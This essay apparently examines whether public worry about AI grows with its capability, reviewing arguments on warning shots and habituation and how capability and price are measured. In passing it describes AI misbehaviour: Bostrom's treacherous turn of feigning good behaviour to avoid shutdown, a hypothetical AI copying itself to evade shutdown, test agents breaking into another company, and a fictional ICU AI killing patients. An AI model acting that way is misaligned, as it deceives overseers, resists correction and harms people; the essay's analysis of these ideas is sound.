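# Whether public concern about AI rises with its power, and how that relationship can be tested

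## The claim and the terms it needs

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry people report when pollsters ask them about the technology. Universities, polling firms and governments have asked the public such questions since the mid-2010s, and the number of surveys has grown since the American company OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Many people who write about AI policy expect the public to worry more as AI systems become more capable and cheaper.

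The Financial Times column *The coming rise of anti-AI populism* says that as the technology becomes more powerful, "the anxiety will only intensify". In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (an American foreign-policy institute), expects AI policy to be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential race, because the disruption that AI brings will become personal to voters and then political.

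Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asks US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The share who said they were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. *Artificial Debates*, a newsletter essay on AI and populism, gives the 2023 figure from the same series. AI improved quickly for much of the time between 2023 and 2026. McGuire cites two studies in which the capabilities of leading models doubled about every four months from 2024 onwards. Either the claim that concern rises with AI's power is wrong, or it is too loosely worded for these figures to support or contradict it.

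### What "power" and "worry" mean

*Capability* here means what the best AI systems can do, as measured by tests, whether or not the public notices. *Visible capability* is the part that ordinary people encounter by using AI, at work or in the news. The two can differ widely. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than OpenAI's best. When a user asked it how recent its knowledge was, it answered April 2024. In April 2026, OpenAI's most expensive coding tool could reorganise software on its own for an hour. Someone who knew AI only through voice mode was judging technology about two years out of date.

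The *price of a fixed capability* is what it costs to get a given level of AI performance. If a translation of a certain quality costs ten dollars in January and one dollar in December, the price has fallen tenfold, even if the best available translation is no better than before. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, cites estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Computing power is only one part of what a customer pays for, and the range is so wide that it is mostly useful for showing the direction of change. Even if the best system did not improve for a year, last year's best becoming free would change a good deal for a schoolteacher, though little for a laboratory.

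*Real risk* is the probability and size of harm from AI, as distinct from what people believe about it. It doesn't necessarily rise with capability, since a stronger model may have better safeguards and a weaker one may do more damage because anyone can download it. Barnett, who thinks the danger is grave, concedes that it is hard to infer a level of risk from a model's score on standard tests.

Public *concern* is the worry about AI that people report in surveys, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what question they were asked. In a survey by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, participants were on average more concerned about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives. The same person can therefore appear calm or alarmed in the same interview, depending on which effects the pollster asks about.

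*Salience* is how much attention people or the press give an issue, whatever they think of it. Suppose a pollster asks a school bus driver about AI, and she says it worries her a lot because she has heard that software will soon do her son's job as a junior accountant. The pollster then asks which problem facing the country matters most to her. She names the price of groceries, then her health insurance, and doesn't think of AI. Her concern about AI is high, but its salience for her is low. *Are Health Care Costs THE Top Issue for Voters?*, an article from the American health-policy research organisation KFF, makes the same distinction about health care costs: "worries and problems are not the same thing".

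### Four versions of the claim

With these terms the claim splits into four, any of which could hold while the others fail.

In the *steady version*, concern rises roughly in step with capability, and every improvement adds a little worry, as in the Financial Times sentence. This version is the easiest to refute, because a long plateau in concern during fast progress counts directly against it.

In the *visibility version*, concern can stay flat for years while capability grows unnoticed, then jump when people see for themselves what AI has become. *Current attitudes toward AI provide little data relevant to attitudes toward AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for this possibility. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The essay draws a comparison with COVID, when a few very worried people told everyone they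 knew and average attitudes changed within weeks. If that model is right, today's surveys are poor evidence about future attitudes, because respondents have not yet seen what would frighten them. But flat concern today is consistent with the visibility version, so nobody can test it without first stating what kind of event should make concern jump.

In the *price version*, concern rises because AI spreads. As a fixed capability gets cheaper, employers and software companies build it into more things and more people encounter it, so concern rises even if the most advanced AI has not improved. The direction of this effect is uncertain, because cheap AI could instead make people fond of it. Barnett describes a society that comes to depend on AI, and perhaps to enjoy it as a companion or an assistant, and so resists attempts to restrain it.

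In the *harm version*, people respond to damage such as layoffs, break-ins and deaths, not to capability itself. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, an online magazine, suggested in 2026 that the dangers of AI stay theoretical for voters until they see an impact in their own lives. The Financial Times column quotes Matt Gertken, a strategist at the firm BCA Research, who imagines a galvanising event comparable to the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979. But Gertken also allows for a slower route, with discontent building through job losses, inflation and a sense of growing inequality. Harm that accumulates gradually would produce the same rising line on a chart as the steady version, so telling the two apart requires a record of the harms as well as of the models.

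McGuire's forecast combines the steady version (capabilities compound and so does frustration) with the harm version (people lose their jobs and get angry).

### From a release to a survey answer

In every version of the claim, the supposed effect follows roughly the same steps. A company releases a better or cheaper system, people use it or hear about it, they judge what it means for them, and then they answer a pollster's question. A harm enters this sequence a little later than a release, but people still have to experience or hear about it and make sense of it before it can show up in a survey.

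More powerful AI does not always reach the public, because companies do not release everything they build. McGuire notes that leading American laboratories keep their most advanced models from the public for fear of misuse. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) reported in July that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, remained available only to a small number of trusted organisations. People who cannot use such a model can still react to the news that its maker thinks it too dangerous to sell, and that news may well alarm them more than the model itself would.

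Releasing an AI system doesn't guarantee that people will encounter what it can do either. According to the same article, people most commonly use chatbots for basic information search, which Google has offered for two decades. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and a little over 50 million paying subscribers, or about one subscriber for every eighteen users. Only a fraction of those subscribers run coding agents (programs that carry out long software tasks by themselves). Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) cites a post in which Andrej Karpathy, formerly a leading researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, complained that many people base their view of AI on a single session with the free version.

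Even people who encounter the new capability, or are harmed by it, may draw no conclusion about AI. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, gives a fictional example in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. An AI that runs the machines in intensive care units decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead, and several thousand die. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, most of the public has settled on some other explanation or lost interest. The story does not show how often this would happen, but the mechanism is plausible, since a harm that nobody traces to AI cannot raise concern about AI.

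The last link is the survey itself. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a research review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters word and order their questions and on whom they manage to reach. Awareness of AI and beliefs about what it can do are also distinct from attitudes towards it, so if a survey asks only about worry, researchers cannot tell at which link an effect was lost. Worry may also not turn into votes. Dreksler and colleagues stress that what people think about AI, how they feel about it and what they do about it are different. Knowing that a person opposes some use of AI is little help in predicting whether that opposition will affect how they behave in politics.

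### Confounders, mediators and composition effects

Even when capability and concern rise together, the first may not have caused the second. A *confounder* is a third factor that affects both and so makes them look linked. An investment boom could be one. The money could buy chips that make better models possible, and also pay for a data centre on the edge of a town, where electricity bills go up and residents start telling pollsters that AI worries them. Capability and concern would then rise together, but the residents would be just as worried if the new models were no better than the old ones.

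A *mediator* is a step through which a cause produces its effect. Suppose a company releases a striking new model, newspapers write about it for a week, and a reader who never tries the model becomes uneasy. The mediator is the news coverage. Researchers who want to measure the full effect of a cause should adjust for confounders but usually not for mediators. Someone who compares only months with equal amounts of AI news removes the part of the release's effect that came through coverage, and may wrongly conclude that the release had no effect.

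A *composition effect* is a change in an average that comes from counting different people, though no one has changed their mind. Suppose a pollster interviews 50 people under forty, of whom 20 are worried about AI, and 50 older people, of whom 30 are worried. Overall, 50% of the sample is worried. A year later the pollster interviews 30 younger and 70 older people. The proportion worried within each age group is the same, but the overall figure is now 54%, which a newspaper would report as a rise in worry.

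### Who relies on the answer

Some strategies for governing AI assume that public understanding, or public pressure, will arrive as the systems improve. OpenAI's approach, "iterative deployment", is to release each generation of models in turn instead of developing in secret and releasing once. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition lets people experience the benefits and downsides for themselves, and leaves time to adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, restates this argument in *Our principles*, writing that society needs to contend with "each successive level of AI capability". The argument in both documents depends on people seeing what the systems can do and drawing roughly the right lessons from it, though neither document calls for the public to be afraid.

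Other strategies rely more openly on public alarm. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the chance of a backlash strong enough to slow development by 2043 at "fairly high". Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) offers some precedent, observing that demands for government intervention have grown when earlier technologies alarmed people. A narrower hope is that a "warning shot", a harmful but survivable AI failure, would show everyone the danger. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that pauses, mandatory oversight and other measures that now look politically impossible might become discussable after such an incident, but adds that the response could easily be the wrong one. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* doubts its writer's earlier assumption that "politicians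 will wake up" in time, partly because the information people receive has become so poor. Elmore makes the more basic objection that an event works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean. Campaigners therefore have to persuade people beforehand, and if they wait for a disaster, the result will probably be confusion.

Stronger evidence of danger might divide the public instead of making it more concerned. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* gives the example of climate change, where about half of the American public grew more sceptical while the evidence and expert opinion converged. If opinion on AI followed the same pattern, average concern could stay flat while two groups moved further apart.

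The timing of public concern matters as much as its direction. McGuire fears that policymakers who put off serious work until the pressure is overwhelming will react hastily to a crisis. Barnett worries that the pressure may come too late to be useful. Because nobody knows in advance where the point of no return lies, he advises governments to act early instead of waiting for clearer signals. A government that waits for its voters to become alarmed is relying on something close to the steady version, in which worry grows with the danger. If the visibility or harm version is closer to the truth, voters may stay calm until quite late.

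## Why worry might rise with AI's power, and why it might not

### Disruption becomes personal

When McGuire predicts that AI will dominate the 2028 presidential election, his reasoning is roughly this:

- AI's capabilities will keep growing quickly.
- Ordinary people will feel that growth as a loss of work, safety or privacy.
- People who lose something to AI will blame AI and want the government to act.
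- So concern will rise and turn into political pressure.

McGuire calculates that if the best models keep doubling in capability every four months, they will be 250 times more capable by the election. The arithmetic is right (eight doublings make 256), but it is hard to say what that increase would mean for a voter. An accountant, for example, cares whether AI becomes good enough for her employer to do without her, which could happen after a small improvement or fail to happen after a large one.

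McGuire admits that nobody knows whether job losses will stop at entry-level work or spread across most occupations. But even the optimistic forecasts include some short-term losses, and he doubts that productivity statistics will comfort the people who lose their jobs. He also expects anger about surveillance, because the American government can already buy records of people's movements and spending from data brokers, and AI makes it practical to search all of them. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* makes a similar forecast for Britain, where parents, artists and opponents of data centres were already campaigning in April 2026, before the largest disruption.

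The step from loss to political pressure is the least secure. McGuire concedes that AI does not appear on Gallup's list of the issues that matter most to Americans. A commenter on Seth Herd's LessWrong essay *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (2026) cites a poll in which a third of voters put the economy first, 7% put immigration first, and AI did not feature. The commenter expects arguments about immigration and visas for skilled foreign workers to drown out job losses from AI. Herd answers that if immigration is the top issue for only 7% of voters, AI would not need many converts to match it, and that would be enough to change what candidates say and whom they hire. That is a fair point about the numbers, but it doesn't address blame, since a programmer who loses his job to AI and blames foreign workers adds nothing to concern about AI.

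### Scares, experts and existing dislike

Herd starts from the dislike of AI that already exists, citing a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which concern about AI outstripped excitement by three to one, before any clear job losses. As capabilities improve, he expects job losses, frightening incidents and alarm among experts, each of which should add to the dislike. He expects the rise to be uneven, and again compares it to the sudden change of attitudes over COVID. He also thinks that by the election most people will have had an unsettling encounter with a capable AI agent, or will know someone who has.

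Alarm among experts matters here because laypeople take their cues from experts they trust. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat behaved aggressively towards some users, and the press covered this heavily. Herd's earlier essay, *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, records that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, became more worried about AI at around this time. Marcus was troubled by how hastily OpenAI and Microsoft had released the models, but he had not come to think they were any more intelligent. So even in one of Herd's own examples, a scare raised concern mainly through the companies' conduct, and only indirectly through capability.

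*Warning Shots: A Theory*, an August 2026 newsletter essay, takes the more optimistic view that concern grows without any disaster. Its writer has seen worry spread for more than fifteen years, and "very fast since the start of 2026". But someone who has spent fifteen years talking about the dangers of AI will have met an unusual sample of people. The essay also compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments seem to have grasped before anyone had detonated one. It argues that politicians who realise AI could kill them too should take it as seriously as the threat of war. A commenter objects that most beliefs are emotional and change only when something visceral happens, but thinks a vivid enough fictional scenario might be sufficient.

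If concern does depend on a disaster, only some kinds of disaster would raise it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), a LessWrong analysis whose writers want an immediate halt to the development of more powerful general AI, lists the conditions. The event must come early enough to matter, make an impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. People must also connect it with AI, whether or not AI was responsible, and respond by wanting less AI, though they could easily want more.

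Few of the likely disasters meet all of these conditions. If someone used AI to start a pandemic, investigators might never find out, since the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, and doctors would probably use AI to fight the disease. Cyberattacks are easier to trace to AI, and people notice them when they interrupt daily life. When criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in 2021, drivers queued at petrol stations and bought fuel in a panic, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. But the obvious response to AI-assisted hacking is to buy AI-assisted defence, which is Anthropic's stated reason for continuing to release models that hackers can misuse. The writers want governments to act now, which gives them a motive to be gloomy about waiting, but their point about tracing the cause still holds.

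### Falling prices

Cheaper AI reaches more people, which could raise concern about misuse as well as about work. More employers could afford to replace staff with AI, and more criminals could afford to misuse it. McGuire makes a similar point when he observes that AI lets the government analyse everyone's data "at trivial cost". *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* applies the argument to hacking, citing an operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which an AI agent had carried out most of the work by itself. Anthropic concluded that sophisticated cyberattacks had become substantially easier to perform. The analysis adds that models anyone can download keep improving, and nobody has a way to safeguard them.

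AI might instead make voters more content by lowering prices. One contributor to a LessWrong discussion suggested that the backlash could be far weaker than people expect if AI causes the prices of some goods to collapse. The contributor had concluded from the 2024 elections that voters tolerate unemployment more readily than rising prices, but still thought this outcome unlikely. It would require companies to pass their savings on to customers, and on goods that people care about, since cheaper legal contracts won't do much for someone who is worried about the rent.

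Even if prices fall, voters may not credit AI. Anton Leicht points out in *Seductive Salience*, an essay on the politics of AI policy, that the benefits of a general-purpose technology are usually spread thinly. The economy grows a little faster, and nobody can say how much of the growth came from AI. Layoffs at a particular company, by contrast, make a good news story. People can see for themselves what they gain from using AI, but Leicht notes that many already use it heavily and it is still very unpopular.

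### No fire alarm

The best-known argument against expecting concern to rise with capability is in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It starts from a 1968 psychology experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked groups of three students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those seated with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time.

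Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look foolish, so each person tries to appear calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it gets people to act because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody needs to be embarrassed about leaving.

Yudkowsky argues that AI will give many warning signs but no clear alarm, because people can always explain an advance away. When IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for a machine than they had thought. The public can't count on experts to settle the matter either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of eminent AI researchers, most of whom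 had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

Yudkowsky predicts that if there is a public panic about AI, it will be "uncorrelated with real timelines" and might follow a Hollywood film. His argument is therefore compatible with any level of public concern, and denies only that people can judge from that level how close the danger is. The argument is also specifically about AGI, and a translator who is losing clients can worry about AI without any opinion on when AGI will arrive.

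Later writers have found similar behaviour on a smaller scale. Scott Alexander, in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), describes a system that proposes hypotheses in computer science, tests them and writes up the results, though experts found its papers trivial. He expects one of its successors to get a paper into a real journal eventually, "and nobody will be convinced of anything". *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on LessWrong, reports a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics would change their minds most if an evaluation group found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. That is a tenfold increase, but someone who puts the chance at 1% is still unlikely to join a protest.

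Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that people rarely wait for an alarm, and often ignore the alarms they get. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that she found, a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was ringing. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop killed ten people, all in the restaurant, apparently because diners were reluctant to leave their meals or go without paying. Grace thinks embarrassment slows the growth of concern but doesn't stop it, because as evidence accumulates, a few people risk looking silly by speaking up early, which makes it easier for others to agree with them. A summary of her essay *Beyond fire alarms* lists climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons among the risks that people came to take seriously without any single moment when worry became acceptable.

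Grace's account fits the history of other risks better, but she says little about speed and admits that the process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge.

### Smarter systems may look safer

Better AI could also reassure people. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a scenario in which early AI systems make conspicuous mistakes. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires on civilians. The public argues about regulation while engineers build smarter systems, which crash less often and hit fewer bystanders. People reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Anyone who still predicts disaster has a record of false alarms and faces an industry with a lot of money at stake.

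The conclusion holds until an AI becomes capable enough to pursue bad goals effectively. Such a system might behave well while it is weak, to keep its makers from switching it off or changing it, and then behave badly once nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*. Before the turn, concern would fall while risk rose, and people would have good data for feeling reassured.

The argument depends on AI having a good safety record, and so far the record is mixed. Herd mentions the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company. Greater reliability also wouldn't reassure people who are worried about their jobs, since an AI that makes fewer mistakes is a better replacement for them. Bostrom's mechanism is therefore more plausible for fear of accidents than for concern about AI in general, and a survey with one broad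 question would mix the two. For ordinary products, a fall in fear might be justified, since people should be less afraid of driverless cars if the cars crash less.

### Getting used to it

People can also stop reacting to a technology because it has become familiar. *Last Call for the AI Ark?* (2026), a personal blog post, suggests that hype and fear about AI peaked around 2023 and have declined ever since. Its writer still finds chatbots astonishing, but says that in daily life they are often just a handier search engine. On this view, much of the fear comes from novelty, which wears off with use, and each new model seems much like the last to someone who uses it for simple tasks such as finding recipes. Each release should therefore alarm people less than the one before, or alarm them only briefly.

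*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* offers a slightly different explanation. AI may now be improving so quickly that casual readers of the news see only steady progress, much as a spectator at the trackside can't tell a racing car doing 150 mph from one doing 400 mph. People who have got used to AI know what it can do and no longer mind, whereas these readers never noticed the change and might still be frightened if somebody explained it.

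*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* finds the same gradual acceptance in the use of armed machines. Drones delivering tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused outrage in the region but no lasting response. The press covers robot assaults in Ukraine as defence-industry news.

The blog post's account is doubtful as a description of the last three years, since the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI was as high in June 2026 as in 2023. It is also limited as a prediction, because people may get used to a chatbot without getting used to unemployment or to an agent that acts on its own.

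### Belief follows party

*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, which draws on a 2013 study by the political scientist Deborah Lynn Guber, attributes the American split over climate change to social rewards. People gain by sharing the important beliefs of those around them, so they find supporting arguments easier to think of and opposing arguments unpleasant to dwell on. Once a party has a position on AI, its supporters would interpret each new model to fit that position, with one side seeing proof of danger and the other seeing more hype.

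Herd doubts that people simply harden their views whenever they meet contrary evidence (the "backfire effect"), because this seems to happen only in some situations. That leaves room for persuasion. Herd also writes in both of his essays that beliefs about AI are still weak and don't yet follow party lines closely, which helps too. McGuire likewise finds calls for regulation on the left and the right. But the lack of polarization today is poor evidence against polarization later, because under the theory, polarization begins when parties take sides, and they have only started to do so on AI.

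### More concern, different politics

Leicht also expects that once AI becomes a major political issue, its unpopularity will be only weakly connected to its real risks. AI affects people through complicated systems, Leicht argues, so voters will struggle to tell what it has done. When fear of job losses becomes prominent, people will blame AI for unemployment whatever its cause. Politicians will connect AI to causes they already support. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career attacking corporate power, now supports a pause in AI development, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican critic of the large technology companies, has turned against the AI laboratories. How unpopular AI becomes would then depend on how well it fits existing grievances and how aggrieved people feel.

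If he is right, a recession could raise concern about AI in a year when the models barely improved. He also expects the resulting policy to be volatile and imprecise. Public anger helped defeat proposals in Congress to stop states from regulating AI because opponents only had to agree that they disliked them, but they agree much less on what to do instead. LabourList similarly expects public pressure to make policy more reactive, and *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), a newsletter essay, claims that caring a lot about AI is no longer associated with knowing a lot about it.

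Campaigners reply that AI companies will spend heavily to prevent any regulation, so only public pressure can move them. Leicht calls this a rational reaction and urges the companies to compromise before campaigners turn to public pressure. He also accepts that some measures, such as large-scale redistribution to displaced workers, will never pass without it. He acknowledges that settling the technical questions quietly, as he prefers, is less democratic. He would let elected officials try to produce a policy first and have voters judge the result, which assumes that the officials would use the time to produce one.

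### What each argument predicts

Few of these writers say what evidence would change their minds, so the last column of the table is inferred from their premises.

| Argument | Level of concern | Timing | Who moves first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire: disruption becomes personal | Rises and becomes a voting issue | By the 2028 election, as losses mount | People who lose work | Large layoffs that people blame on AI, with no rise in concern among those laid off |
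| Herd: job losses, scares and expert alarm add up | Rises in jumps from a high base | Soon after striking events | Experts and people who have met capable agents, then their friends | Several well-known incidents with no lasting change in opinion |
| Falling prices spread AI | Rises even if the best models stall | After prices fall and employers adopt AI | Workers whose tasks have become cheap to automate, victims of misuse | AI spreads through workplaces and concern there stays flat or falls |
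| Cheaper goods soften the backlash | Flat or falling | When savings reach the shops | Households short of money | Prices fall noticeably because of AI and concern rises anyway |
| Yudkowsky: no fire alarm | Any level, unrelated to how near AGI is | Unpredictable | Nobody, as each person waits for the others | An advance short of AGI that convinces nearly everyone AGI is close |
| Grace: concern ratchets up | Rises slowly | Gradual, with no single turning point | People willing to risk embarrassment | Years of growing evidence and open discussion with no rise |
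| Bostrom: smarter looks safer | Falls as systems become more reliable | A long decline before any treacherous turn | People who rely on the systems daily | Accidents become rarer and fear of accidents grows |
| Habituation | Jumps after a novelty, then subsides | Within months of each surprise | Regular users, who calm down first | Concern stays high among regular users long after the novelty has gone |
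| Polarization | Flat on average, with a widening gap | When party leaders take sides | Committed party supporters | Parties take opposite sides and their supporters grow more worried together |
| Leicht: AI absorbs other grievances | Follows the economic and cultural mood | Downturns and election campaigns | Politicians looking for an issue | Concern follows advances in AI closely while the general mood stays the same |

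## How AI's power, its price and public worry are measured

Testing these arguments requires measures of both AI's power and public worry. Test scores, prices or the number of users could serve as the measure of power. Dozens of survey questions measure worry, and two of them can give opposite impressions of the same country in the same month.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers usually test AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Each benchmark is useful only for comparing models within a limited range of ability, so no single benchmark can measure AI's progress over many years. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was much better than its predecessor, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Strong models all get close to full marks on an easy test.

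Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this problem by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of them work, uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The idea comes from school testing, where two pupils who sat different exams can be compared if enough other pupils sat both, because those pupils' results show which exam was harder.

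Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. It then assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise with capability around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

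Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the known scores. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% is weak evidence of the model's capability. Finally, it sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 is at 150.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the ECI to an IQ test and says that a single value means nothing by itself, but that differences between values are meaningful. A rise of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Because Epoch estimates all the scores together, new results can change a model's score even if nobody has retested that model. A researcher who compares the ECI with a series of surveys should therefore take all the values from one edition of the index.

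Ho and colleagues concede that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on an image benchmark, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular tests, which makes the index overstate their capability. Still, the ranking looks fairly solid. *Messier* (2026), a large collection of test results for AI agents, uses different data and ranks 74 models in much the same order as the ECI, with a correlation of 0.84 (identical rankings would give 1). But both scales consist of benchmark results, so they would share any weakness that benchmarks have in common.

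A reader of the LessWrong announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, commented that the index excluded models from before 2023. Pew first asked Americans about their concern in November 2021 and asked again in December 2022, so that version of the index has no capability score for either survey date.

### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI capability in hours and minutes of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred software tasks. METR records how long each task takes a human expert, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled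 person two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter.

The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports how long a task successive AI models could complete. The figure was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. It rose to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

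The largest of these steps depends on whether growth is measured in added time or in doublings. The time horizon grew by three and a half minutes from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by nine hours from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, but it doubled three times in the first step and only twice in the second. The ECI behaves more like a count of doublings, since Epoch estimated at its launch that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. Ho and colleagues likewise found that their capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

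The choice of unit matters for the steady version of the claim, in which concern rises in step with capability. If capability is measured in hours, almost all of the increase in worry should have come since 2025, but if it is measured in doublings, the increase should be spread over the whole period. Neither unit is obviously right for worry, so a researcher should choose one before looking at the survey results.

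The recent values are also very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few harder ones to show where it would fail. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, it recalculated horizons for only 14 of 33 models (METR, 2026). It left out the early models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, partly because they would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

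The writer Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. A computer can mark every task automatically, none involves working with other agents, and few have penalties for mistakes. He adds that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR (2026) similarly writes, in a note on the measure's limits, that all the tasks in one of its main sets are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration.

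METR has since tried to widen the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update included longer and more open-ended tasks. Models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

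These objections weaken claims about what AI can do in an office more than claims about which model is stronger, on which the ECI and the time horizon mostly agree. But one could also affect the trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, the AI that people encounter at work has improved more slowly than either measure suggests, which would make a plateau in public concern less surprising.

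### Why the public sees something else

The ECI and the time horizon were not designed to track what ordinary people notice. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's time-horizon chart covers only programming and AI research, and does not measure how many jobs AI can displace. The ECI is broader. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers test AI, it covers coding, mathematics, tasks for agents, knowledge and writing. Casual users would notice little of the improvement in most of these areas.

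Some of the AI that people do notice falls outside those areas. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March 2026 telephone poll of 1,397 American adults, in which 28% said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had made it. Fake videos could become far more convincing, and alarm many people, without raising the ECI.

The best models may also be unavailable to anyone outside the company that made them. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for three unreleased models that were better than anything the public had seen. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index behind this estimate may exaggerate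 the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

Even customers who have the newest model may feel that AI has got worse. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted, and that most of the feedback was negative. A measure of visible capability would have to test the versions most people use on the tasks they use them for.

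### The price of a fixed capability

To measure this price, a researcher chooses a level of performance, such as GPT-3.5's score on some benchmark, and finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. AI companies charge software developers by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Stanford University's AI Index 2025 estimates that a million tokens at GPT-3.5's level cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. Companies usually charge less for text the customer sends than for text the model writes, and the estimate blends the two prices.

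The price fell 286-fold in 23 months, halving about every 12 weeks. That is a factor of about 19 per year, within the range of 3 to 60 that Barnett cites for computing power. A travel company that used 100 million tokens a month to read and answer its customers' emails would have paid roughly $2,000 a month at the start and $7 at the end. The estimate is best treated as an order of magnitude, since a different model might match GPT-3.5 on another benchmark, and its price would be different.

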